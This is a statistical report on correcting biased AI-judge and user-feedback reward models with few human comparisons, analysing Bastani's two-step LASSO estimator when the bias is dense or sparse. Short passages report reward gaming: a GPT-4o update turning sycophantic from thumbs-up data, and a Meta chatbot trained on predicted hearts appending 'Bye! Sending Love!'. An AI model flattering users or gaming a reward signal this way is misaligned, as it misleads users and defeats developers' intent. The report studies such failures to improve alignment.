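# Correcting a proxy reward model with few human labels: sparse-difference transfer learning when the bias is not sparse

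## The problem: many cheap labels, few trusted ones

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. Suppose a developer wants a reward model to reflect people's judgments and has two sets of comparisons to train it on. In one set, an AI judge (a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers) has compared a million pairs. In the other, people have compared 500. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of one AI comparison at less than a cent, so a million human comparisons would cost at least a million dollars.

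In this report, the 500 human judgements are the true labels and the million AI verdicts are the proxy labels. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) proposed a way to use true labels to correct a model that learned from proxy labels, for problems such as predicting purchases from clicks. The method, a form of transfer learning, keeps the model fitted to the proxy labels and uses the true labels only to estimate how that model differs from the one human judgement would have produced. It can work with few true labels because it assumes that the difference is sparse, meaning that it lies in a few features of the answers. It is much less clear what happens when the difference is not sparse. The relevant work includes theorems, simulations, measurements of how AI judges and users depart from careful human judgement, and experiments that train language models on corrected labels.

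### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale, so most reward models learn from pairs. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two answers, and r(x, y) for the score of an answer. Then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

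Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain why annotators' choices can be random even when one answer really is better. They derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that every answer has a fixed value, that each annotator misjudges it by some personal amount, and that the difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that the formula began as a way of rating players who meet many times. It still works well for that, and one public leaderboard rated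 130 language models from more than 1.7 million votes. In reward modelling, however, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, let alone for one that does not exist yet.

The remedy is to compute the score from features of the answer. A language model already turns any text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, which one can write φ(x, y). Suppose the developer freezes the network, so that training leaves its weights alone, and adds one linear layer on top with coefficients β. The score is then r(x, y) = β·φ(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

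P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]).

This is ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison is one data point, the inputs are the differences between the two answers' features, and the outcome is which answer won. The number of features, d, is large. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3. They add that developers usually train the whole network, not just the last layer. The linear version is therefore a simplification, but it is the version for which the theory of sparse differences gives precise results.

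The features need not come from a network. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits the same kind of regression to votes from a French site where users compare two chatbots, and its inputs include differences in how the two answers are presented. The coefficient on length, for example, measures how strongly a difference of one standard deviation in length is associated with winning the vote, whereas a single coefficient on a network's representation has no such plain interpretation.

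### Where the cheap labels come from

Proxy labels for language models come mostly from AI judges and from the behaviour of users.

With an AI judge, the probability that the judge picks an answer replaces the probability that a person would, and the supply of labels is practically unlimited. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. People disagree with each other and with themselves, but their errors partly cancel, whereas an AI judge repeats the same error however many labels it produces. Developers of reward models are now used to very large datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes a series of models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

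User behaviour costs even less to collect, since users produce it anyway, but it is harder to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they assembled a million labelled examples in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%. A missing heart usually means nothing. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model copying as the product of two factors, whether the user likes the answer and whether the user is inclined to act. An uncopied answer may be bad, or it may be a good answer in a friendly conversation where hardly anybody copies anything. The data therefore contain no definite negatives, and some kinds of answer draw reactions far more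 readily than others.

Companies have treated such signals with varying caution. Meta used comparisons by trained annotators as the primary reward for its social chatbots, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and rolled the update back within days because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that this data had likely contributed, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

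### Three obvious things to do

The developer with a million proxy labels and 500 true ones could fit the reward model to the proxy labels alone, to the true labels alone, or to some mixture. To compare these options, let β_proxy be the coefficients one would get from unlimited proxy labels and β_true those from unlimited true labels, on the same features. The proxy bias δ is the difference:

β_true = β_proxy + δ.

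If the AI judge rewards length more than people do, the entry of δ for length is negative. (Bastani calls the true labels "gold".)

The error of an estimate consists of bias, which would remain however many labels of the same sort one collected, and variance, which comes from the luck of the particular sample. A fit to the proxy labels has very little variance, but it converges on coefficients that differ from the right ones by δ. A fit to the true labels doesn't have this bias, but with only 500 labels its variance is so high that its coefficients may be far from the right ones. With 4,096 features it doesn't even have a unique solution, because there are more coefficients than labels and infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the labels equally well.

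Bastani works with linear regression, where each label is a number rather than a choice, and measures error as the sum of the coefficients' absolute errors. With 100 uncorrelated features on a standard scale and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a fit to 500 true labels is off by about 0.036 per coefficient on average, or 3.6 in total. In a fit to a million proxy labels, noise accounts for only 0.08 in total, and the rest is the sum of the absolute entries of δ. So the proxy labels alone give a smaller error than the true labels alone as long as that sum stays below about 3.5. This limit is rather generous, which explains why people use proxies they know to be biased.

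Simply pooling the two sets of labels achieves nothing, because the true labels would make up 0.05% of the data. The developer can give the true labels more weight, or fit two models and average the coefficients, but Bastani proves that neither helps much. Even with the best possible weight, either method reduces the error by at most a constant factor compared with the better of the two simple fits. If the proxy fit gets weight w in the average, each coefficient keeps a fraction w of the bias and takes on a fraction 1 − w of the noise from the small sample, and one of those fractions is always at least a half. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn that, for language models too, adding a few human comparisons to a large number of AI-labelled ones does not in general remove the bias and may reinforce it.

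Now suppose that δ equals 3 on one of the 100 features and zero on the other 99. The proxy fit has an error of about 3.1, the fit to the true labels still has 3.6, and the best average of the two has about 3. A developer who knew which feature was biased could take its coefficient from the true labels and the other 99 from the proxy labels, which would reduce the total error to about 0.1. All of the gain comes from treating one coefficient differently from the rest, which an average with a single weight can't do. But the developer doesn't know which feature is biased.

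### Finding the few features: LASSO and ridge

Estimating δ directly, by regressing the difference between the true labels and the proxy model's predictions on the features, gains nothing without a further restriction. This regression has as many unknowns as fitting the true labels directly, and when the fit has a unique solution, adding the estimated δ to the proxy coefficients gives exactly the fit to the true labels. In regression, the restriction is usually a penalty on large coefficients.

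Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) instead uses λ times the sum of their absolute values. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held out from the fit. The two methods behave very differently despite their similar formulas.

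Take two uncorrelated features on a standard scale, and suppose that the unpenalised estimates of the bias are 1.0 for length and 0.1 for the number of headings. Because the features are uncorrelated, each coefficient has its own small problem to solve. Write z for the unpenalised estimate and t for the value to choose:

- ridge minimises (t − z)² + λt², which gives t = z / (1 + λ);
- the LASSO minimises (t − z)² + λ|t|, which moves z towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero if it gets there.

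With λ = 0.25 for ridge and λ = 0.4 for the LASSO, both methods shrink the large estimate from 1.0 to 0.8. Ridge shrinks the small estimate from 0.1 to 0.08, while the LASSO sets it to exactly 0.

The LASSO can set a coefficient to exactly zero, rather than just making it small, because the absolute value has a corner at zero and rises at its full rate from there. Moving t from 0 to 0.01, towards the estimate of 0.1, lowers the squared error by 0.0019. This step adds 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 to the LASSO penalty, which is more than the error falls, so the coefficient stays at zero. It adds only 0.25 × 0.01² = 0.000025 to the ridge penalty. Because a square is flat at zero, a small first step adds almost nothing to the ridge penalty, so ridge moves the coefficient away from zero whenever the data point even slightly in some direction. Correlated features and logistic regression make the arithmetic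 more complicated, but the LASSO penalty still has its corner.

Whether it helps to set small estimates to zero depends on whether they are noise or real bias. Suppose 99 features are like the headings, each with an estimated bias of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If all of that is noise, ridge leaves a total error of 7.9 in those features and the LASSO leaves none. If all of it is real, the LASSO misses all 9.9 of the total bias, while ridge misses only 2.0. The LASSO also shrinks the estimate for the feature it does find, from 1.0 to 0.8.

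Bastani's two-step estimator fits the proxy model first and then uses the LASSO on the true labels to estimate δ. Where the LASSO sets a coefficient of δ to zero, the estimator keeps the proxy model's coefficient. The approach assumes that most coefficients need no correction. Bastani argues that some underlying mechanism, unknown in advance, often affects only a subset of the features. On a hotel-booking site, for example, customers click on expensive rooms that they would never pay for, so clicks and purchases differ mainly in how they depend on price.

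### Three ways for the bias not to be sparse

The assumption that an AI judge differs from people in the way a click differs from a purchase could be wrong in at least three ways.

The bias may be spread over many features. For example, the judge's preferences may differ slightly from human preferences in tone, structure, vocabulary, caution and hundreds of other respects. This is a dense bias, as in the case above where all 99 small estimates were real. A milder version is soft sparsity, in which most entries of δ are non-zero but their absolute values have a small sum, so a few large entries dominate. The LASSO can then pick out the large entries and lose little by ignoring the others.

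The bias may also be simple, but not in the features the developer uses. Suppose the judge's only fault is that it favors long answers. With length as a feature, δ has one non-zero entry. A network's representation has no entry for length and encodes it, if at all, as a combination of entries, perhaps all 4,096 of them. A bias of size 1 along an evenly spread combination becomes 4,096 entries of 1/64 each, and the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 64. The judge is the same and the sum of squares is still 1, so the change of coordinates doesn't affect ridge, but for the LASSO a small sparse bias has become a large dense one. The developer can easily fix this example by adding length to the features, but only if they suspect length in the first place. User reactions can raise the same difficulty. In the account of Wang and colleagues, the chance that a user copies an answer is the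 chance that the user likes it times the chance that such a user acts. This rule is simple, but it multiplies where a linear correction adds, and there is no particular reason to expect only a few non-zero coefficients.

Finally, the bias may change as training proceeds. The system being trained, called the policy, moves towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, so its answers come to differ from the ones that people and the judge compared. Liu and colleagues note that accuracy on the original distribution of answers does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. In a linear model, δ can then change, because the coefficients are only the best straight-line summary of the answers used in the fit, and different answers can have a different summary. Heart reactions at Meta are an example. Users often gave a heart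 as they ended a conversation warmly, and when Han and colleagues trained a chatbot too hard against the predicted hearts, it began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". A warm goodbye had mostly been a sign that a conversation had gone well, but after this training it no longer was. True labels on the earlier conversations, however many, would have contained little information about how people judge a chatbot that says goodbye all the time.

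## Theory when the bias is sparse: the two-step estimator and its guarantee

If δ is sparse, with only s non-zero entries, five hundred true labels may be enough to find and correct them. Bastani (*Management Science*, 2021) proved a bound on the error that remains. The bound is small even with few true labels, but it requires many proxy labels.

### The two steps

Write Y for a list of labels and X for the table of features, with one row per labelled item. ‖v‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries of a vector v, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Step one is ordinary least squares on the proxy data:

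β̂_proxy = the β that minimises (1/n_proxy)·‖Y_proxy − X_proxy β‖₂².

Step two uses only the true data, and penalises the distance from the result of step one:

β̂ = the β that minimises (1/n_true)·‖Y_true − X_true β‖₂² + λ·‖β − β̂_proxy‖₁.

An ordinary LASSO penalises the distance from zero, which makes sense if most features don't matter. Bastani allows every feature to matter to people, provided that most of them matter just as much in the proxy labels.

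A change of variables turns step two back into a familiar problem. Put δ = β − β̂_proxy, so that β = β̂_proxy + δ, and the objective becomes

(1/n_true)·‖(Y_true − X_true β̂_proxy) − X_true δ‖₂² + λ·‖δ‖₁.

The bracket contains the proxy model's errors on the items with true labels. If the proxy model scores an answer 7 and people score it 5, the entry is −2. Step two is therefore an ordinary LASSO regression of these errors on the features, which standard statistics packages can run. Adding the estimated δ to β̂_proxy gives the corrected model.

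When the penalty λ is large enough, every entry of δ is zero and the estimator returns the proxy model. As λ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the fit to the true labels alone, if that fit is unique. With 4,096 features and 500 labels it isn't, and the result approaches, among the fits that match every label exactly, the one whose coefficients are closest to the proxy model's in total absolute distance. A weighted average of the proxy model and this true-label fit has the same endpoints and differs only in between, where it moves all coefficients in the same proportion.

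Step two needs the coefficients from step one but not the proxy data, so a hospital can correct another hospital's published risk score without seeing that hospital's patient records. A developer who has both datasets could fit both sets of coefficients at once, with a penalty on their difference. Bastani points out that fitting them together changes little when there are far more proxy labels than true ones, because the proxy labels then determine β̂_proxy almost by themselves.

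### The assumptions in plain words

Bastani assumes that δ is sparse, that both kinds of label are linear functions of the features plus independent noise, and that large noise values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The noise in a true label may be correlated with the noise in the proxy label for the same item. Three further assumptions concern the coefficients and the data.

- The absolute values of the true coefficients have a sum of at most some constant b. This doesn't make them sparse, since d coefficients of 1/d each have a sum of 1.
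- The covariance matrix of the features in the proxy data is invertible, so no feature is an exact combination of the others. Its smallest eigenvalue, ψ, measures how far the data are from that situation. With standardised features the eigenvalues average 1, so ψ is at most 1, and nearly redundant features push it towards zero.
- The true data satisfy a compatibility condition, which replaces invertibility where there are fewer labels than features.

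The compatibility condition takes some unpacking. Let S be the set of biased features, let u be a possible mistake in the estimate of δ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features in the true data. Then uᵀΣu is the average squared change in the predictions that the mistake causes. The condition is that for some φ > 0, every u whose entries outside S have a total absolute size of at most three times that of the entries inside S satisfies

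‖u_S‖₁² ≤ (s/φ²)·uᵀΣu.

The condition means that an error in the coefficients must change the predictions if it falls largely on the biased features. Suppose the judge is biased about length, and in the 500 answers with true labels the number of headings rises in exact proportion to length. If both features are standardised, adding 1 to the length coefficient and subtracting 1 from the headings coefficient changes no prediction. The developer can't tell from the data which feature is responsible, so the condition fails. The same redundancy between two unbiased features can be harmless. If the covariance matrix of the true data is invertible, the condition holds automatically. Otherwise the developer can't simply check it, because it depends on which features are biased, and the developer doesn't know that.

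### The error bound beside those of simpler methods

Bastani bounds the expected total absolute error of the coefficients in the worst case over all problems that satisfy the assumptions. The table gives the order of each bound, without constants and logarithms. The last column applies the formulas to the example from the previous section, which has 100 uncorrelated features, noise of standard deviation 1, 500 true labels, a million proxy labels and a bias of 3 on a single feature.

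| Method | Order of the total error | Kind of bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | d·σ_true/√n_true | Lower | 4.5 |
| Proxy labels only | ‖δ‖₁ + d·σ_proxy/√n_proxy | Lower | 3.1 |
| Average of the two fits | The smaller of the two above | Lower | 3.1 |
| One fit with extra weight on true labels | The smaller of the two above | Lower | 3.1 |
| Two-step estimator | The larger of s·σ_true/√n_true and s·d·σ_proxy/√n_proxy | Upper | 0.1 |

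The comparison is fair because the lower bounds limit how well the simpler methods can do in the worst case, and the upper bound limits how badly the two-step estimator can do. To prove the lower bounds, Bastani needs only one example, in which the features are uncorrelated and the noise is normal. In that example, each coefficient of the fit to the true labels has an average absolute error of σ_true·√(2/(π·n_true)), so the total over all d coefficients is d times that. Weighting the true labels more heavily gives the same coefficients as averaging the two fits, so one proof covers both methods.

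Ridge regression on the true labels does no better when they are reasonably plentiful. When they are very few, its error levels off, because a strong penalty sets nearly all coefficients close to zero, which gives an error of at most b. A fairer comparison with the two-step estimator would use ridge that shrinks towards the proxy coefficients instead of zero. Bastani has no separate theorem for this version of ridge, but the lower bound for averaging covers it too, because with uncorrelated features it moves every coefficient the same fraction of the way from the proxy fit to the true fit, as averaging does.

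In the bound for the two-step estimator, s·σ_true/√n_true is the usual error of a LASSO that estimates a vector with s non-zero entries from the true labels. It has s in place of d and does not depend on the size of the bias, so a judge that is very wrong about length is no harder to correct than one that is moderately wrong. The other term, s·d·σ_proxy/√n_proxy, comes from the noise that step one leaves in the proxy coefficients. In the example, this term is the larger one, even with a million proxy labels.

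### Why the LASSO can find a target that is not sparse

One objection to the method is that the vector step two has to estimate isn't sparse. Step one returns β_proxy + ν, where ν is the estimation error, so step two would have to add δ − ν to reach β_true. In the example, ν has 100 entries of about 0.001 each, and none is exactly zero. Standard theorems on the LASSO for sparse vectors therefore don't guarantee that the method works.

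The objection turns out to be manageable because ν is small. The proof starts from the fact that step two returns a minimum, so the objective there is no higher than at the ideal answer δ − ν. Bastani chooses λ large enough to outweigh the chance correlation between any feature and the noise in the true labels. Expanding both sides, dropping a term that cannot be negative and dividing by λ then gives

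4·(mistake on unbiased features) ≤ 6·(mistake on biased features) + 6·‖ν‖₁,

where each mistake is the total absolute difference between the estimate and δ on those features. The proof now splits into two cases.

If ‖ν‖₁ is no larger than the mistake on the biased features, the right-hand side is at most 12 times that mistake. The mistake on the unbiased features is then at most three times the mistake on the biased ones. The compatibility condition covers this case, which is why its definition includes the number three. The usual LASSO argument then works, with a few extra terms for ν.

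If the step-one noise ‖ν‖₁ exceeds the error on the biased features, the same inequalities limit the total error to 5·‖ν‖₁. Bastani doesn't need the compatibility condition in this case. The estimate may be wrong about which features are biased, but only by amounts comparable to the noise already in the proxy coefficients.

Putting the cases together, Bastani shows that the total error is below

5λ·(1/(4ψ²) + 1/ψ + s/(2φ²)),

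except with a probability of at most

2d·exp(−λ²·n_true/(200·σ_true²)) + 2d·exp(−λ²·n_proxy/(2d²·σ_proxy²)).

A larger λ makes the guarantee more certain but weaker. To keep both exponential terms small, λ has to be of order σ_true/√n_true + d·σ_proxy/√n_proxy, up to logarithms. Multiplying this by s gives the bound in the table. (To bound the average error as well, Bastani modifies the estimator to return all zeros in the rare event that its coefficients have a total absolute size above 2b.)

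### Several judges with different biases

The argument fails if the error from step one is neither sparse nor small, and a developer can easily create such an error by combining several proxies. Suppose ten AI judges each have ten biased features, mostly different ones. The average of their ten models may be biased in 100 features, and more labels from the same judges would not remove that bias. Xu and Bastani (2021), in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*, prove that averaging first and then correcting with the LASSO can lose the advantage of sparsity in this way.

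Their remedy is to fit a model to each source and combine the coefficients one feature at a time with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Ten judges with ten biased features each have 100 biased coefficients in total, so at most 33 features can be biased in three or more judges. For all other features, a mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values is barely affected by the biased judges. The combined model is then biased in a few dozen features at most, and the LASSO can correct those with the true labels. If all ten judges overrate length, trimming doesn't reduce that bias, and the LASSO has to correct all of it with the true labels.

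### What "exponentially less" means

The abstract of the published paper says that the estimator can reach the same accuracy with "exponentially less true data (in the number of features d)". This refers to the number of true labels needed to reduce the total error to a level ξ smaller than ‖δ‖₁, which proxy labels alone could never achieve. According to Bastani, any of the simpler methods needs on the order of d²·σ_true²/ξ² true labels, however many proxy labels there are. The two-step estimator needs about s²·σ_true²·log²(d·σ_true/ξ)/ξ², given enough proxy labels.

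If ξ and σ_true both equal 1 and 5 of 100 features are biased, d² is 10,000 and s²·log²d is 25 × 21.2, or about 530. Both figures leave out constants, so they can be compared with each other but don't give the number of labels needed. The ratio is about 19, which is a useful improvement, but most people would not call it exponential.

The word describes what happens as features are added and s stays fixed. With 10,000 features, 5 of them biased, d² grows to 100 million, but s²·log²d grows only to about 2,100. This 100-fold increase in features multiplies the first requirement by 10,000 and the second by 4. That is very attractive for a reward model with thousands of features, if the number of biased features stays at 5.

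If s grows in proportion to d, the exponential gain disappears. With 5% of the features biased, the second requirement at d = 10,000 becomes 500² × 84.8, or about 21 million units, compared with 100 million. The ratio falls from 19 at d = 100 to less than 5, because log d grows while s/d stays fixed. Under these formulas, the advantage disappears once s reaches about d/log d, which is about 22 biased features out of 100.

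### From numerical labels to choices between answers

A comparison between two answers produces a choice, not a number, so a Bradley–Terry reward model needs a logistic version of the method. Bastani extends the estimator to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Each step keeps its form, but the negative log-likelihood replaces the squared error. It measures how improbable the recorded choices are under the model.

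For reward models, step one is an ordinary logistic regression of the AI judge's choices on the feature differences between the two answers. Step two estimates δ by fitting a logistic LASSO to the human choices, with the proxy model's predicted reward difference between the answers as a fixed offset. The noise assumption holds automatically, because a choice coded as 0 or 1 can't have extreme values. The other assumptions apply to differences between answers. A feature that is the same for both answers, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out, and the developer has to drop it to keep the covariance matrix invertible. If the judge overrates length in essays but not in code, δ can capture this only through added features such as "length, if the prompt is about code".

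The error bound keeps the same order but has an extra factor of 1/m, where m is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over the range of possible scores. For the logistic function this curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. It is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.045 at a lead of 3, where the better answer wins 95% of the time, and 0.0067 at a lead of 5. If leads of 5 occur in the data, 1/m is 150, compared with 1 in linear regression. Some penalty is reasonable because people nearly always agree about a very lopsided pair, so another vote on it adds almost no information. But m depends on the single most lopsided pair, so the factor can be very large even if most pairs are close.

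Logistic coefficients also depend on how consistent the labeller is, and this can hide a sparse bias. If a judge has exactly the same tastes as people but half as much random error, all its coefficients are twice as large, so where people prefer the better answer 73% of the time, the judge prefers it 88% of the time. Every feature that affects preferences then has a non-zero entry in δ, even though the judge and people rank all answers identically. This problem is realistic because AI judges tend to be less noisy than people. For numerical outcomes, Bastani recommends rescaling the proxy labels before step one. On a travel site where clicks are about ten times as frequent as bookings, each click would count a tenth as much. With comparisons, the developer can instead multiply all proxy coefficients by one common factor, estimated from the true labels before running the LASSO. A few hundred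 comparisons are plenty to estimate this one number.

### How many proxy labels the theorem requires

The theorem also shows how plentiful the proxy labels must be. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its second term is s·d·σ_proxy/√n_proxy. With σ_proxy = 1, this term falls to 1 when the number of proxy labels reaches s²d². For d = 100 and s = 5 that is 250,000 labels, which an AI judge can produce for very little money. But a representation with 2,048 features, 10 of them biased, requires 100 × 2,048², or about 420 million. Restoring the squared logarithm would multiply that figure by 58. Without it, the term is about 20 with a million proxy labels, and would still be 4 with the 26 million preference pairs behind the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

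The theorem does not rule out the method for reward models on network representations, although part of its requirement is a real constraint.

The part that belongs to the problem itself is d². Even if the judge had no bias whatsoever, a developer would have to estimate 2,048 coefficients from its verdicts, each with an error of about 1/√n_proxy, and the sum of those errors falls to about 1 only at around 4 million labels. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity*, prove a lower bound that applies to every possible estimator when several linear models differ from a common one in at most s coefficients. For one proxy source and one true source with equal noise, the error is at least of order

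s·σ/√n_true + d·σ/√(n_true + n_proxy).

The first term matches Bastani's up to logarithmic factors, so no method could need substantially fewer true labels in the worst case. The second term lacks the factor s, so a version of the method that attained this bound would need about 4.2 million proxy labels in the example instead of 420 million.

Huang and colleagues also give an estimator that matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For each coefficient, it takes a weighted median of the separate fits, then replaces the median wherever a source's own fit differs from it by more than a threshold. With only two sources, the weighted median is the fit with the larger weight, here the proxy fit. The method therefore keeps the proxy coefficients except where the fit to the true labels is clearly different, much as the LASSO does. However, with d features, the main version needs somewhat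 more than d·log d true labels, which is over 15,000 for 2,048 features. A developer with 500 labels would have to use a variant for small samples.

The extra s in Bastani's bound seems to come mostly from how the proof sets λ. The proof requires λ to exceed the noise from both steps, so the LASSO shrinks each of the s corrections by an amount that includes the noise of step one. A developer could instead set λ according to the noise in the true labels alone. Bastani's intermediate inequality then limits step one's contribution to 5·‖ν‖₁ plus a second term, which is proportional to the average squared prediction error due to ν divided by λ. This second term can be large when the features all move together, which the proof allows. If the features are roughly uncorrelated, it is about d times smaller, and the factor s drops out of the proxy term.

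Chang, Russo and Paul (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Heterogeneous transfer learning for high-dimensional regression with feature mismatch*, for a harder problem in which some features are missing from the true data and have to be filled in from the others. They use the same two steps and, like Bastani, assume that only the difference between the models is sparse. Their condition for the error to vanish is that n_proxy is much larger than (d·log d)², again without a factor s². This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For 2,048 features, (d·log d)² is about 240 million.

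### Why the bound does not predict typical performance

An upper bound has to hold for every problem that satisfies the assumptions, and each inequality in the proof makes the bound looser. The example with 100 uncorrelated features and one bias of 3 is simple enough to compare the guarantee with the actual error. Here ψ and φ are both 1, so the bound is 8.75·λ. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, λ must be about 1.83, which gives a bound of 16, more than four times the error of the fit to the true labels alone.

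The estimator does far better than this. With λ = 0.3, it shrinks the estimated bias by 0.15. The noise in the estimates for the other 99 features has a standard deviation of 0.045, so it rarely exceeds 0.15, and the LASSO nearly always sets those entries to zero. The total error is about 0.23, with 0.15 from length and 0.08 from the remaining noise in the proxy coefficients. Even with the excessive penalty of 1.83, the error would be only about 1.

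The theorem's formula is impractical for choosing λ because it also contains the noise levels and b, which a developer does not know. Bastani recommends cross-validation instead, and found in simulations that the formula did about as well, but only after tuning its constant to one tenth.

Measuring error by the total absolute error also makes the requirement for proxy labels look worse. A total of 1 over 2,048 coefficients is an average of 0.0005 each. If the errors are spread evenly and the features are uncorrelated and standardised, the error in a typical answer's score is only about 0.02, because most of the small errors cancel. Huang and colleagues' lower bound on the sum of squared errors is of order s·σ²/n_true + d·σ²/(n_true + n_proxy). With 10 biased features, 500 true labels and a million proxy labels, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.002. By this measure, a million proxy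 labels are ample, and the main limit is the number of true labels.

For a reward model, though, there is a reason to use the sum of absolute errors. It limits the error in the score of any answer whose features are bounded, even one where all 2,048 small errors push the score in the same direction. Such an answer is very unlikely to turn up by chance, but training a policy against the reward model amounts to a search for answers whose scores are too high.

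## Theory when the bias is spread over many features

Any bias satisfies the sparsity assumption if s is large enough, since one can always set s = d, as Bastani points out. The two-step guarantee then becomes the larger of

d·σ_true/√n_true and d²·σ_proxy/√n_proxy.

The expression on the left is the error of a fit to the true labels alone. The full bound also multiplies it by log(d·n_true), which is about 11 for 200 features and 400 true labels. So if every feature is biased, the method has a worse guarantee than discarding the proxy labels would give. The expression on the right also requires enough proxy labels. With equal noise in both kinds of label, it is smaller than the expression on the left only if n_proxy exceeds d²·n_true, which is 16 million in this case.

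Even this guarantee fails when there are few true labels. If all features are biased, the compatibility condition must hold for every possible error, which requires the covariance matrix of the true data to be invertible. The matrix can be invertible only if there are at least as many true labels as features, so the theorem gives no guarantee to a developer with 500 labels and 4,096 features.

The lower bound of Huang and colleagues, which applies to every estimator, also becomes d·σ/√n_true when s = d and proxy labels are unlimited, so this rate reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, not a loose upper bound. If each entry of δ can take any value, the proxy coefficients contain no information about the true ones. *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) proves something similar for models that predict several outcomes from the same features.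 When the sources differ greatly from the target, no estimator can improve on the target-only rate across the whole class of problems, even with every source sample.

In these worst cases the bias is both large and dense. A developer who uses a proxy presumably thinks it is roughly right, so it is more useful to hold the size of the bias fixed and vary only the number of features it is spread over.

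### The same amount of bias in four features or in 200

Consider an example with 200 uncorrelated, standardized features, 400 true labels, and noise with a standard deviation of 2. The developer has so many proxy labels that the proxy coefficients are exact. The example has two versions, and the squared entries of δ sum to 1 in both. Four features have a bias of 0.5 each in the concentrated version, while all 200 have a bias of about 0.0707 each in the spread version. The error measure is now the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, which for these features equals the average squared error in the score of a new answer.

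With 400 human labels, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of 2/√400 = 0.1, so a fit to those labels alone has an error of 200 × 0.1² = 2. The uncorrected proxy's error is its squared bias, 1, so the proxy does better than the fit even though there are two human labels per feature.

A common LASSO threshold is one that the noise rarely exceeds. The largest of 200 noise values is usually below 0.1 × √(2·log 200), or about 0.33. In the concentrated version, an entry of 0.5 normally exceeds this threshold, and the LASSO shrinks it by 0.33. The remaining squared error is 0.33² from the shrinkage plus 0.1² from the noise, or about 0.116 per entry and 0.46 for all four. The other 196 estimates are pure noise, and the LASSO sets nearly all of them to zero.

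In the spread version, an entry of 0.07 exceeds the threshold only if the noise adds 0.25, or 2.5 standard errors. On average, this happens for about one of the 200 features. The LASSO sets the rest to zero, and the error stays at 0.997.

Ridge multiplies every estimate by the same fraction c. It misses a fraction 1 − c of each bias, which adds (1 − c)² × 1 to the squared error, and the remaining noise adds c² × 2. The total is smallest at c = 1/3, where it equals 4/9 + 2/9, or 0.67. It depends on the biases only through their sum of squares, so the result is the same in both versions.

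| Method | Four entries of 0.5 | 200 entries of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels alone | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Proxy, uncorrected | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LASSO correction, usual threshold | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| LASSO correction, best threshold | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Ridge correction, best penalty | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Cross-validation would often choose a threshold below 0.33, and the table shows the most this could help. In the concentrated version, the best threshold is about 0.17, which halves the shrinkage of the four real entries and lets in only a little noise. In the spread version, the best threshold is about 0.13, and it barely helps because real bias and noise look much the same at that level.

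If the same squared bias is divided equally among a different number of features, the LASSO with the usual threshold beats the best ridge correction as long as no more than six features share it. With the best threshold, it does so up to about 30 features, or 15% of the total. So in this example, the LASSO can beat the best ridge correction even when the bias is only moderately sparse, if the developer tunes the penalty well.

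In the spread version, ridge removes only a third of the squared error, because the 400 labels contain twice as much noise as bias. But that is still better than the LASSO, which removes almost none. Several transfer methods build on ridge, including the one in *Transfer Learning for Moderate–Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (Lyu, Guo and Liu, 2026).

### Soft sparsity

As an example of soft sparsity, suppose the j-th feature has a bias of 0.78/j, so the biases are 0.78, 0.39, 0.26, 0.20 and so on. All 200 entries are non-zero, and their squares again sum to 1. At the usual threshold, the two largest entries leave squared errors of about 0.12 and 0.10. The LASSO sets nearly all the others to zero, which adds another 0.23. The total is about 0.45, practically the same as with four biased features.

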